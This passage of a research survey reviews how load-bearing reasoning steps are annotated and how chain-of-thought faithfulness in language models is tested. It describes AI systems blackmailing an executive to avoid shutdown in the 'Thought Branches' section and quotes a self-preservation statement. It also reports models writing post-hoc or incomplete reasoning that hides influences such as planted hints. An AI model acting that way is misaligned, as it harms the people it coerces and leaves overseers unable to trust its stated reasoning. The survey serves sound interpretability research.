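The broadest recent comparison is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), which uses one yes/no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies. The tasks include judging whether a text concerns taxes or uses moral rhetoric. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled 100 texts per task with identical instructions.

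Agreement between models and people closely followed agreement among people. In the seven more reliable tasks, average human alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against humans. In the other seven, human alpha was 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Models also disagreed more with people and with one another on texts that divided people.

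Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't automatically treat a model's disagreement with a person as the model's error. That is reasonable, especially where people disagree among themselves. But the tasks in their study concern what a text is about or how it is worded, and none requires working out what a conclusion depends on. The result makes language models promising annotators for load-bearing steps, but researchers still need to test them on that task.

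Two other methods could help with such a test. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replace each human annotator in turn with a model and check whether the group's alpha stays about the same. It did for film ratings, but they could not establish that it did for political fact-checks. Passing this check is weak evidence when the human annotators barely agree, because an annotator who labels at random might not change alpha much either.

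*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's instructions to two new people and uses their errors to estimate how many of the model's errors come from the difficulty of the task. If people err on a share h of items and the model on a share m, the model errors attributed to the task are a share m × h / (h + m) of items. This probably attributes too many errors to the model itself. When both err on 10% of items, the formula attributes only half of the model's errors to the task, even though the model did no worse than the people.

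### Why agreement among models doesn't show validity

A researcher without human labels might rely on agreement among several models instead. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026) had three models label 1,126 mathematical, legal and everyday arguments by the relation each one mainly depends on: inference, analogy, contradiction or division into cases. Each model labelled every argument three times. Alpha over all nine labels was 0.712, with 0.748 for mathematics, 0.582 for everyday arguments and 0.551 for law. The overall figure probably overstates agreement between models, because it counts three runs of the same model as separate annotators.

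Soares de Lima and colleagues say that these figures measure consistency, not correctness. They also made a limited check against labels from legal experts. A court compares two cases when it explains why an earlier one doesn't apply, so the researchers expected the models to label such passages "analogy". The models gave that label to 11 of 22 such passages, compared with 4 of 79 passages that cite earlier cases as authority. The labels therefore reflect a real difference between the arguments, but half of the comparisons didn't get the expected label, which measuring agreement among the models could not have shown.

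Models can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine model judges with known correct labels. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, or 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

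K / (1 + (K − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Using a more varied set of models has limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

This formula has the same denominator as Spearman–Brown, but here r is the correlation between the judges' errors, so a higher r makes each additional judge less useful. In Spearman–Brown, a higher correlation between raters makes their average more reliable because it is a sign that they are measuring the same thing. Without correct labels, a researcher can't tell which kind of correlation is present. People who learned the task from the same flawed guidelines can share errors too.

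Evidence that the annotators' judgments are valid has to come from something other than those judgments. A researcher could write arguments whose load-bearing steps are known in advance and see whether annotators find them. A researcher could also withdraw the steps that annotators marked and see whether new readers lose confidence in the conclusion.

### A protocol for labelling load-bearing steps

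1. **Pilot the question.** Have several people label a few arguments, including one with redundant reasons, and explain their answers.
2. **Write guidelines.** Define "clearly less support", state what background knowledge and starting belief to assume, and give examples on both sides of the line.
3. **Label independently.** Two people label every step without seeing each other's answers or a model's.
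4. **Measure agreement before any discussion.** Use all the steps, and report agreement on the positive label as well as a chance-corrected coefficient.
5. **Adjudicate.** Correct slips and misreadings, but don't force a single answer where both readings are defensible.
6. **Keep the original labels.** Publish them with the adjudicated ones and the reasons for each.

The guidelines may matter more than the choice of annotators. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three of them rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that gain may come from practice, since they wrote the new rules themselves and relabelled the same texts. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people under the new instructions, but two small ones agreed less. For the pilot, they recommend starting with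 a random sample, then reviewing texts on which several models disagree, since these are likely to expose gaps in the guidelines.

Discussing disagreements between rounds also helps. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts checked claims against medical reviews, and their kappa rose by about 0.11 to 0.17 in the round after such a discussion.

When annotators label independently, a form like the one for *GRACE* makes adjudication easier. On that form, annotators who mark a step as unfaithful choose an error type, explain the error, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They can also flag a step for a second opinion.

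Measuring agreement after removing hard cases makes a task look easier than it is. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier project in which pairwise kappa between annotators initially ranged from 0.10 to 0.51. The project then kept only the sentences on which most annotators agreed, settled the remaining disputes by consensus, and reported kappas of 0.35 to 0.67.

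Keeping the original labels also lets a researcher show how much the results depend on the disputed steps. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating results twice, once counting every ambiguous item as negative and once counting them all as positive. In the example of 100 steps, the annotators agreed on five load-bearing steps and disputed ten. Suppose adjudication shows that two of the disputes came from annotator slips, with one of those steps load-bearing and the other not, and that either label is defensible for the remaining eight. The share of load-bearing steps is then between 6% and 14%, and someone deciding what to verify should check all 14 steps that might be load-bearing.

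## Testing whether a model's answer depends on a step

Readers can judge which steps an argument needs, but to find out which ones a model used, a researcher has to change the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes. The table lists the main ways to do this, starting with those that need the least access to the model.

| What the researcher does | Access needed | What they measure | What it may mean if nothing changes |
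|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the reasoning short or adds a mistake | The model's text | How often the answer stays the same | The model had already settled on its answer, didn't need the reasoning or corrected the mistake |
| Deletes one sentence | The model's text | How often the answer changes | Another step or the question itself leads to the same answer |
| Has the model write again from one sentence onward | The ability to continue partial reasoning | How far the mix of answers shifts | The model reaches the same answers another way or makes the same point later |
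| Trains the model to forget a step | The model's weights | Whether it answers differently | The training failed, the model has another route or the step played no part |
| Overwrites the model's internal state at a step | The model's weights | Whether the answer changes to a predicted one | The model doesn't use the step, or it stores the content elsewhere |

### Truncating and corrupting the text

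Many later tests build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which Tamera Lanham and colleagues published in 2023. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut off its reasoning after each sentence and had it answer immediately. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the first model continued from there.

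The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model scored 96% on the easiest set with or without reasoning, so it had little need for the reasoning there. But a model's answers can depend on reasoning that barely improves them. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers were the second most sensitive in both tests.

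Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, and with a paraphrase, which made little difference. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from its content rather than its length or exact wording.

Later researchers have measured confidence as well as answers. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step, removed everything after it and recorded the margin by which the model preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. When they did this to Google's Gemma-2-9B on logic puzzles, the margin grew by about half, although the model had answered 99% of the puzzles correctly. A change in confidence can therefore reveal an influence that doesn't show in the final answer, and that influence may be harmful.

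Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, after which steps contribute little. On school mathematics, however, the horizon fell at step 5 of 6, so only one step came after it.

### The commitment boundary

In June 2026, Scalena and colleagues used truncation to find where a model settles on its answer. They cut the chain after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it, p. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence i with the largest rise:

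i* = the i that maximises p(i) − p(i − 1)

The study kept only chains where the model was wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This excludes questions the model could answer without reasoning.

The rise was usually abrupt. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the remaining reasoning was hedging and rechecking that did not change the answer.

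They then corrupted numbers on either side of the boundary. With 20% of the numbers changed, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because when Scalena and colleagues corrupted the steps after the boundary, they left the sound reasoning before it in place. Corrupting half the numbers in the later steps changed the answer in 28% of runs, which shows that the model still read those steps. Steps after the boundary normally don't change the answer, but errors in them can. Scalena and colleagues add that these steps may have uses that a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

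### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six kinds of question: the sentiment of film reviews, school mathematics, news topics, medicine, common sense and science. They split each model's reply into sentences and ran two main tests:

- *Necessity:* they deleted one sentence, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. The score is the share of deletions that changed the answer.
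- *Sufficiency:* they showed the model the question and one sentence. The score is the share of sentences that recovered the original answer.

They combined the scores as necessity × (1 − sufficiency), which is close to 1 when nearly every sentence is necessary and almost none is sufficient alone. The table gives some of the results, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Medicine: necessity | Medicine: sufficiency | Medicine: accuracy |
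|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 1.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 4.0% | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 64.6% | 22.1% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 24.4% | – | 100% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "genuine" if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points and more than 20% of steps are necessary. They call it "scaffolding" if accuracy rises that much but few steps are necessary, and "decorative" if neither condition holds.

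Basu and Chakraborty also wrote artificial reviews to test whether the task affects how often a step is necessary. When a review had a single cue, such as one negative word, deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed Claude's answer 3% of the time. When the cues conflicted, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, it did so 35% of the time. The rate rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that conflicting cues make these models use their reasoning, and do so more than chains of arithmetic do. The second claim is wrong for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answer changed 43% of the time on arithmetic.

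The first claim has another possible explanation. When the evidence is nearly balanced, a small change can reverse the verdict, just as the museum's decision is easier to change when the odds are close to its threshold. Necessity could therefore rise even if the model gave each sentence the same weight as before.

It is also unclear what reasoning the study tested. The steps are sentences from each model's reply, but the paper doesn't specify whether they include the reasoning that some models produce before replying. Ten of the 16 models have public weights, so researchers can in principle read all their output. Of the other six, OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, while Anthropic and Google generally supply summaries for Claude and Gemini. The remaining two are versions of Grok-4, one of which reasons before it replies. If the steps come only from the reply, they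 may be an explanation that the model produced after reaching its answer. The model could also reason through the question again during each test.

All 16 models date from early 2026 or before, so the figures don't describe today's leading models.

### Why an unnecessary step isn't always decorative

A model can use its reasoning and still score near zero on necessity if the reasoning contains redundant support. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain the lowest scores. They say that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step disrupts at most one of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% would then require at least 1,000 routes.

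But 1/k is only an upper limit. When either of two routes is enough on its own, necessity can fall to zero, as in the adviser's note, where no single deletion changes the verdict.

A model can also get the answer from the question alone. Basu and Chakraborty included the full review in every test, and one review was just "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 needed no reasoning to classify this as negative, so its perfect sufficiency score on that review is weak evidence about the sentences it wrote. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate on sentiment without reasoning as with it, so it didn't need the reasoning, but it may still have used it when it had it.

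A third possibility is that the remaining text still contains the conclusion. In one medical example, step 3 contains a blood finding, and step 11 contains the diagnosis and the answer. The model can still copy the answer from step 11 when step 3 is deleted.

High necessity scores can mislead too. The sentiment task has two possible answers, so guessing would match the original about half the time, but o4-mini recovered its answer from single sentences only 1.6% of the time. Shuffling its sentences also changed the answer 91% of the time. Blank or unreadable replies counted as changed answers would produce this pattern.

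A similar problem occurred elsewhere in the study, where the program that extracted answers about news topics misread Claude's replies. Correcting it raised Claude's accuracy from 27% to 86% and cut its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Gemini's and Nemotron's medical results also combine high necessity with low accuracy. Basu and Chakraborty say that Gemini really did reach wrong conclusions, but a model unsure of its answer may change it after any edit.

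These problems also weaken the study's main explanation, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps. The best example of this is o4-mini. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, so Basu and Chakraborty classified that model as lacking that reinforcement learning based on its behavior in the tests.

### Weakening the other steps first

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with redundancy by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps corrupted. They cut the reasoning off after the step, ask for an answer and record the probability of y*, the answer the model gives after its full reasoning. If s is the original step and s′ a corrupted version:

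N = P(y* | intact context, s) − P(y* | intact context, s′)

S = P(y* | corrupted context, s) − P(y* | corrupted context, s′)

True Thinking Score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N measures necessity, and S measures whether the step can support the answer when the rest of the reasoning is weak. Because of the absolute values, a harmful step can score as high as a helpful one.

For example, suppose a model's confidence matched the invented odds for the adviser's note, and the specialist's verdict came last. Removing the verdict would lower the probability of a later date for the picture from 0.999 to 0.987, so N is about 0.01. Without the pigment and the dealer's record, the verdict raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.69, so S is 0.49. The score is 0.25, although the verdict would have seemed hardly to matter if tested by deletion alone.

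Scores on real chains are very uneven. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics, the mean was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7. On another set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring half of one model's steps together, and the model kept most of its accuracy. Removing the steps together gives better evidence that they are dispensable than removing them one at a time, because it rules out the possibility that each was dispensable only while the others remained.

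The score can still miss a step whose effect comes later. For example, the sentence "Let me check the pigment" makes little difference if the model has to answer immediately, but it may lead the model to the fact that decides the case if the model can keep reasoning.

### Resampling from a sentence onward

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested sentences by resampling. They kept the reasoning before a sentence Sᵢ and had the model write the rest 100 times, then did the same from just after Sᵢ. This gave them one set of final answers without the original sentence and one with it.

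Sometimes the new sentence, Tᵢ, means much the same as the old one. They therefore counted only the runs where a language program rated the two as dissimilar (Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ). The importance of the sentence is then

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL [ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where A′ is the answer without Sᵢ and A the answer with it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

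D_KL [P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) × ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

Suppose a model advises against buying the picture in 90% of runs with a certain sentence and in 60% without it. The sentence's importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be 0 if the two percentages were the same.

Bogdan and colleagues studied one 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Plans and expressions of doubt had more effect than calculations, but calculations appeared to matter most when the researchers instead forced an answer after each sentence. The results probably differ because a plan often determines which calculation follows, so the calculation seldom changes the direction of the reasoning.

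Bogdan and Macar describe a model working out how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, overlooking a leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it suggested converting the number to decimal instead, which led to the right answer. When the model wrote something else at that point, it usually got the problem wrong.

The main drawback is the amount of compute required. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence means more than 14,000 per chain. A null result is still ambiguous, because the model may omit a point from one sentence and make it in the next.

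### Forgetting a step and patching activations

With access to a model's weights, a researcher can test the information stored in them as well as the reasoning the model has written. The unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues targets only a step's content words, so that the model can still write out reasoning. The researchers then ask the question again without any reasoning. They check that the model has become less likely to produce the step, that its answers to 20 other questions stay mostly the same and that its general knowledge is intact.

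Making a model unlearn at least one reasoning step changed its answer for 22% to 71% of chains, depending on the model and question set. Adding a mistake to the text changed the answer for 16% to 65%. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of 16 comparisons, so text edits may miss knowledge that a model can recall without reading it. But the comparison covers only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. A changed answer after unlearning shows that the model needed the knowledge in the step, but doesn't show whether it needed to write the step down.

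*Activation patching* changes what the model computes while it writes. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. In September 2026, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested patching on artificial lookup tasks, in which a model followed a trail of two to six facts about invented words. The test has four stages:

1. The model solves a task and states each result along the way.
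2. The researchers change one fact so that one step has a different result, and run the task again.
3. They copy the activations from the changed step into the same step of the original run.
4. They check whether the final answer becomes the one that the changed step implies.

The last stage makes this stricter than most tests, because an answer that changes merely because the patch disrupted the model doesn't count.

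In Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 76.9% of stated steps passed. Patching a random position produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time, and patching a position after the answer never did. Editing the text of the same steps produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how many steps are load-bearing, especially on the easiest tasks, where the gap was 20 points.

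That may be partly right, but patching also misses some real dependence. Patching the original fact in the question, on which the answer certainly depended, produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Part of the gap between 76.9% and 88.2% could therefore come from imperfect patching.

A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters relied on its steps less as the tasks grew longer. Its pass rate fell from 68% on tasks with two facts to 30% on tasks with six, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79%.

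This would be hard to repeat with the adviser's note. Each lookup step leads to exactly one next step, so the researchers know what answer a changed step should produce. But if the specialist had instead dated the picture to the 1650s, the pigment would still be a reason not to buy it, so the predicted answer would not change.

### What changes outside mathematics

In mathematics, a researcher can make a small, standard change to a step by shifting a number slightly, as Zhao and colleagues did with shifts of up to 3. Reasons in prose have no equivalent. "A specialist judged it a later work" could become "A specialist suspected it was a later work", "A student judged it a later work" or "A specialist judged it an early work", and there is no scale for comparing these changes.

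Zhao and colleagues deleted steps that had no numbers, but they corrupted the earlier steps only by changing numbers. If an argument contains no numbers, the "corrupted" context is therefore identical to the intact one, so N and S are equal and the score no longer accounts for redundancy.

For commonsense questions, GPT-5 rewrote the step instead. One question asked where someone would find magazines alongside many other printed works. GPT-5 changed "bookstores" to "train stations" in the statement that bookstores are designed to sell books and periodicals. But "train station" was one of the other options, so the new sentence both removed the support for the right answer and supported a wrong one. Separating these effects also requires a version of the step that supports none of the options.

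Open-ended answers cause a second difficulty because someone must decide which ones count as the same. "Don't buy the picture" and "Wait for a second laboratory test" both advise against buying now, but only the first rejects the picture. Treating every difference in wording as a changed answer would make every step look important, while broad categories could hide real changes.

### Resampling blackmail and hiring decisions

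*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to decisions that can't be settled by calculation. In one scenario, an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers took 20 chains of thought from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and resampled each sentence 100 times. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

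The models often repeated an idea after the researchers removed it. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed away, and called the number of attempts the sentence's *resilience*. They also calculated importance using only runs where nothing similar appeared later:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL [ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them hardly affected the decision, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more.

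The result for plans follows partly from how it was measured. A run that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, so choosing runs without the plan comes close to choosing runs without blackmail. The finding on self-preservation doesn't have this problem. It shows that statements about self-preservation had little influence, but the model could still have had a motive it didn't state. Macar and colleagues also say this finding isn't definitive.

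They also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model itself generated at that point had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A null result from a handwritten edit may therefore mean only that the sentence didn't fit the chain.

In one study, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. The researchers grouped similar sentences from many reasoning chains and measured how much each group changed the chance of a yes. Saying that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model towards no. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already led the model to that answer.

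Testing a single step can also find almost nothing when many steps each have a small effect, as a final experiment shows. The researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose chains that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, along with the first part of one of those chains. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump, because many sentences had each pushed it slightly toward that answer.

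### Choosing a test

With access only to a model's replies, a researcher can delete steps one at a time and in groups. If the model can continue partial reasoning, resampling is better for plans, doubts and other steps that work through what follows. Patching suits cases where a changed step implies a known answer. For any of them, a few controls make the result easier to interpret:

1. **Define the same answer in advance.** For the adviser's note, the categories might be "buy", "don't buy" and "wait for more tests". Have a person check a sample of the sorting without knowing which version of the reasoning produced each answer.
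2. **Repeat the original.** Answers vary even when nothing changes. If they are split about evenly and each version has 100 runs, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could be chance.
3. **Ask the question without reasoning.** If the model nearly always gives the same answer anyway, a null result from deleting a step says little.
4. **Remove copies of the conclusion.** Otherwise the model can read its answer from a later sentence.
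5. **Make edits that shouldn't matter.** Paraphrase the step, and separately delete an irrelevant one, such as the remark that the picture is handsome. If these change the answer as often as the real test does, the model is reacting to the editing.
6. **Count unreadable replies separately.** A blank reply is not a changed answer.
7. **Test combinations.** For the adviser's note, remove the specialist's verdict, then the two pigment steps, then all three. If only the last removal changes the answer, the model can use either line of evidence when the other is missing.

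## Judging faithfulness from the two kinds of evidence

Judging whether written reasoning is faithful requires both readers' labels and tests on the model. The table covers a hypothetical case in which a language model wrote the museum adviser's note, and researchers then changed the note's steps and recorded the new advice.

| | Load-bearing for the model | Not load-bearing for the model |
|---|---|---|
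| Load-bearing in the argument | Without the pigment evidence (steps 3 and 4), the model advises buying. It relied on a reason it gave. | The advice stays the same without the pigment evidence, even if the specialist's verdict goes too. The model gave a good reason but didn't rely on it. |
| Not load-bearing in the argument | Without the remark that the picture is handsome (step 1), the model advises buying. Its advice depended on something that doesn't justify it. | The advice stays the same without the remark. A reader can ignore the remark. |

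If the model didn't use the pigment evidence, that evidence is still sound and the museum can rely on it. But the museum shouldn't expect the model's conclusion about the next picture to change when a laboratory finds an older pigment.

A trivial remark can affect the model's advice directly or by leading the model to write different steps after it. Researchers can separate these effects by deleting the remark while keeping steps 2 to 7 fixed. If the advice changes only when the model rewrites those steps, the remark affected the advice through them, and the analyst should judge the new steps rather than the remark.

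A sound argument is weak evidence that the model relied on it. *Post-hoc reasoning* is reasoning that a model writes after its answer is already fixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models towards wrong answers and found that their reasoning adapted, sometimes by stating false premises and sometimes by drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from true ones. A careful reader would notice the bad inference. But if a steered model wrote that the blue was ultramarine, which painters did use in the 1650s, only someone with the laboratory report would know that the claim was false.

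### When causal scores don't match the map

The two kinds of evidence can also conflict on how the steps connect. Lee and colleagues compared the links in their ReasoningFlow maps with scores from *attention masking*. To compute each score, they hid one step from the model and measured how much the probabilities of the words in a later step shifted.

They tested QwQ-32B, which was specially trained for long reasoning, and Qwen2.5-32B, which wasn't, on contest mathematics and graduate-level science. With both models and in both subjects, the scores predicted the links little better than a rule that links each step to the ones just before it. They didn't run the comparison on their debate texts.

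One explanation is that the reasoning is unfaithful, and the models write "therefore" between steps that didn't depend on each other. Another is that attention masking measures reasoning poorly. A sentence's wording depends heavily on the sentence before it, which supplies its pronouns and symbols, and masking detects this dependence whether or not the earlier sentence gives a reason.

Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that had no link in the maps. In about a quarter, the map had missed a link. In the rest, the steps were either unconnected or connected only through other steps. Lee and colleagues count both kinds of pair as mismatches, but one step can influence another through the steps between them, so some of the indirectly connected pairs may have deserved their high scores.

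A third possibility is that the maps record how readers understand the text. Levy and colleagues found that readers could barely identify which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. Even when at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only about 40% of the time. High agreement among the people who drew the ReasoningFlow maps is therefore poor evidence that the links exist inside the model.

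All three may be partly true, but the weakness of the measure probably explains much of the result. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched activations in artificial tasks with known dependencies, about three-quarters of the stated steps affected the answer as predicted, so a test more specific than attention masking can agree well with the stated reasoning. Running attention masking on the same tasks would show how many real dependencies it misses. Until that is done, a mismatch between masking scores and an argument map isn't enough to call the reasoning unfaithful.

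### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Suppose the museum's director tells the model, "I think it's a later picture", and this changes its advice. The note mentions the specialist, the pigment and the dealer but not the director. Whether the note is unfaithful depends on what faithfulness requires.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four requirements:

- *Causal relevance:* changing a step should affect the answer.
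- *Causal dependence:* the answer should result from the reasoning and not from something else.
- *Completeness:* the reasoning should disclose every critical cause of the answer.
- *Soundness:* the reasoning should meet the standards of its field, such as logic or law.

The note fails on completeness, although Barez and colleagues don't expect a model to report every internal computation. They are less clear about soundness, since they call the four requirements jointly necessary but also accept that a model can report bad reasoning faithfully. The second position is more convincing. If a model rejects the picture because the dealer's name is unlucky, and says so, its report is faithful even though its reasoning is bad.

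Much of the evidence for unfaithfulness comes from experiments that plant hints in questions. In one that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. About 22% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, relied on chains of thought to explain what a model was doing.

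Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so a chain of thought can omit a cause without misrepresenting the rest. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the form of a professor's opinion, a metadata tag or black squares beside an answer. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it. But many of those chains still affected the answer. In many settings, replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting it did so 60% of the time.

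They then tested whether repeated attempts would produce a chain that mentioned the hint. For each question, they generated 128 chains and kept those that gave the hinted answer. If n chains gave it and c of these mentioned the hint, the chance that a random selection of k chains includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. They averaged this over the questions. With the professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 for 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata tag or the black squares, the scores hardly rose. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three hints, but most with the professor's.

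Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, but faithful@k is weak evidence for this. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who reads a single chain still has an 87% chance of not learning about the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that the score just picks out lucky attempts. They reply that the scores rise steadily, and for some hints but not others. Neither point rules out luck, because the score can never fall as k increases, and it stays almost flat for any hint that chains hardly ever mention. The model that checked for mentions was also unreliable, since only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so. Generating more chains gives it more chances to mark a mention that isn't there.

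Their other main experiment is more persuasive. They took reasoning that a model had written with the professor's opinion in the prompt, and gave it back to the model with the original question and no hint. The reasoning didn't mention the professor, but it still changed the probability of the hinted answer for every small model and question set. It therefore carried some of the hint's influence and wasn't just a justification added afterwards, although someone reading it would not know about the professor.

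Evaluators should report use and completeness separately. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats them as independent properties, since a model can need its reasoning and still rely on something in the prompt that the reasoning omits. The adviser's note would be "used but incomplete" if the advice depended on both the note's stated reasons and the director's opinion, which the note leaves out. That omission is serious because a board that wanted independent advice would trust the note less if it knew of the director's influence.

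### Accurate descriptions and gradual nudges

Reasoning that a model doesn't use can still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. A physician may recognise measles at a glance and write down the signs afterwards. Deleting a line from the notes wouldn't change the diagnosis, but the notes may list exactly the signs that led to it. Such notes fail Barez and colleagues' requirement of causal dependence, although they could be a good guide to the physician's next diagnosis.

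To test whether a description is accurate, researchers have to change the case instead of the notes. *Position* (2026), a paper about making language models consistent with themselves, describes a test in which researchers change the factors in the question that the reasoning called decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For the adviser's note, they could give the model a file with an older pigment and no specialist's letter. If the model then accepts the 1650s date, its account of the evidence was probably accurate, even if deleting steps from the finished note had no effect.

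Some descriptions fail this standard. In research that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues class this kind of description as incomplete rather than false, but the model described a method at least partly different from the one it used.

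An undisclosed influence can also act gradually throughout the reasoning. In the experiment by Macar and colleagues, the professor's hint seems to have made the model slightly more likely to write a favourable point at each step.

In the same way, the director's opinion might lead the model to mention the dealer's earlier copy and leave out the genuine pictures the dealer has sold. Every sentence in the note could be true, and the model could rely on all of them, so a reader would see nothing wrong. An analyst who suspects such an influence should compare the advice over many runs with and without the opinion in the prompt.

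### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, but models also give misleading reasons when nobody has tried to influence them. Arcuschin and colleagues gave 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of questions like the one about the Ajay River. Each pair swapped the two things being compared, so the correct answers were Yes to one question and No to the other. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

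- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On similar questions, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points.
- The correct answer to the less accurate question went against that leaning.

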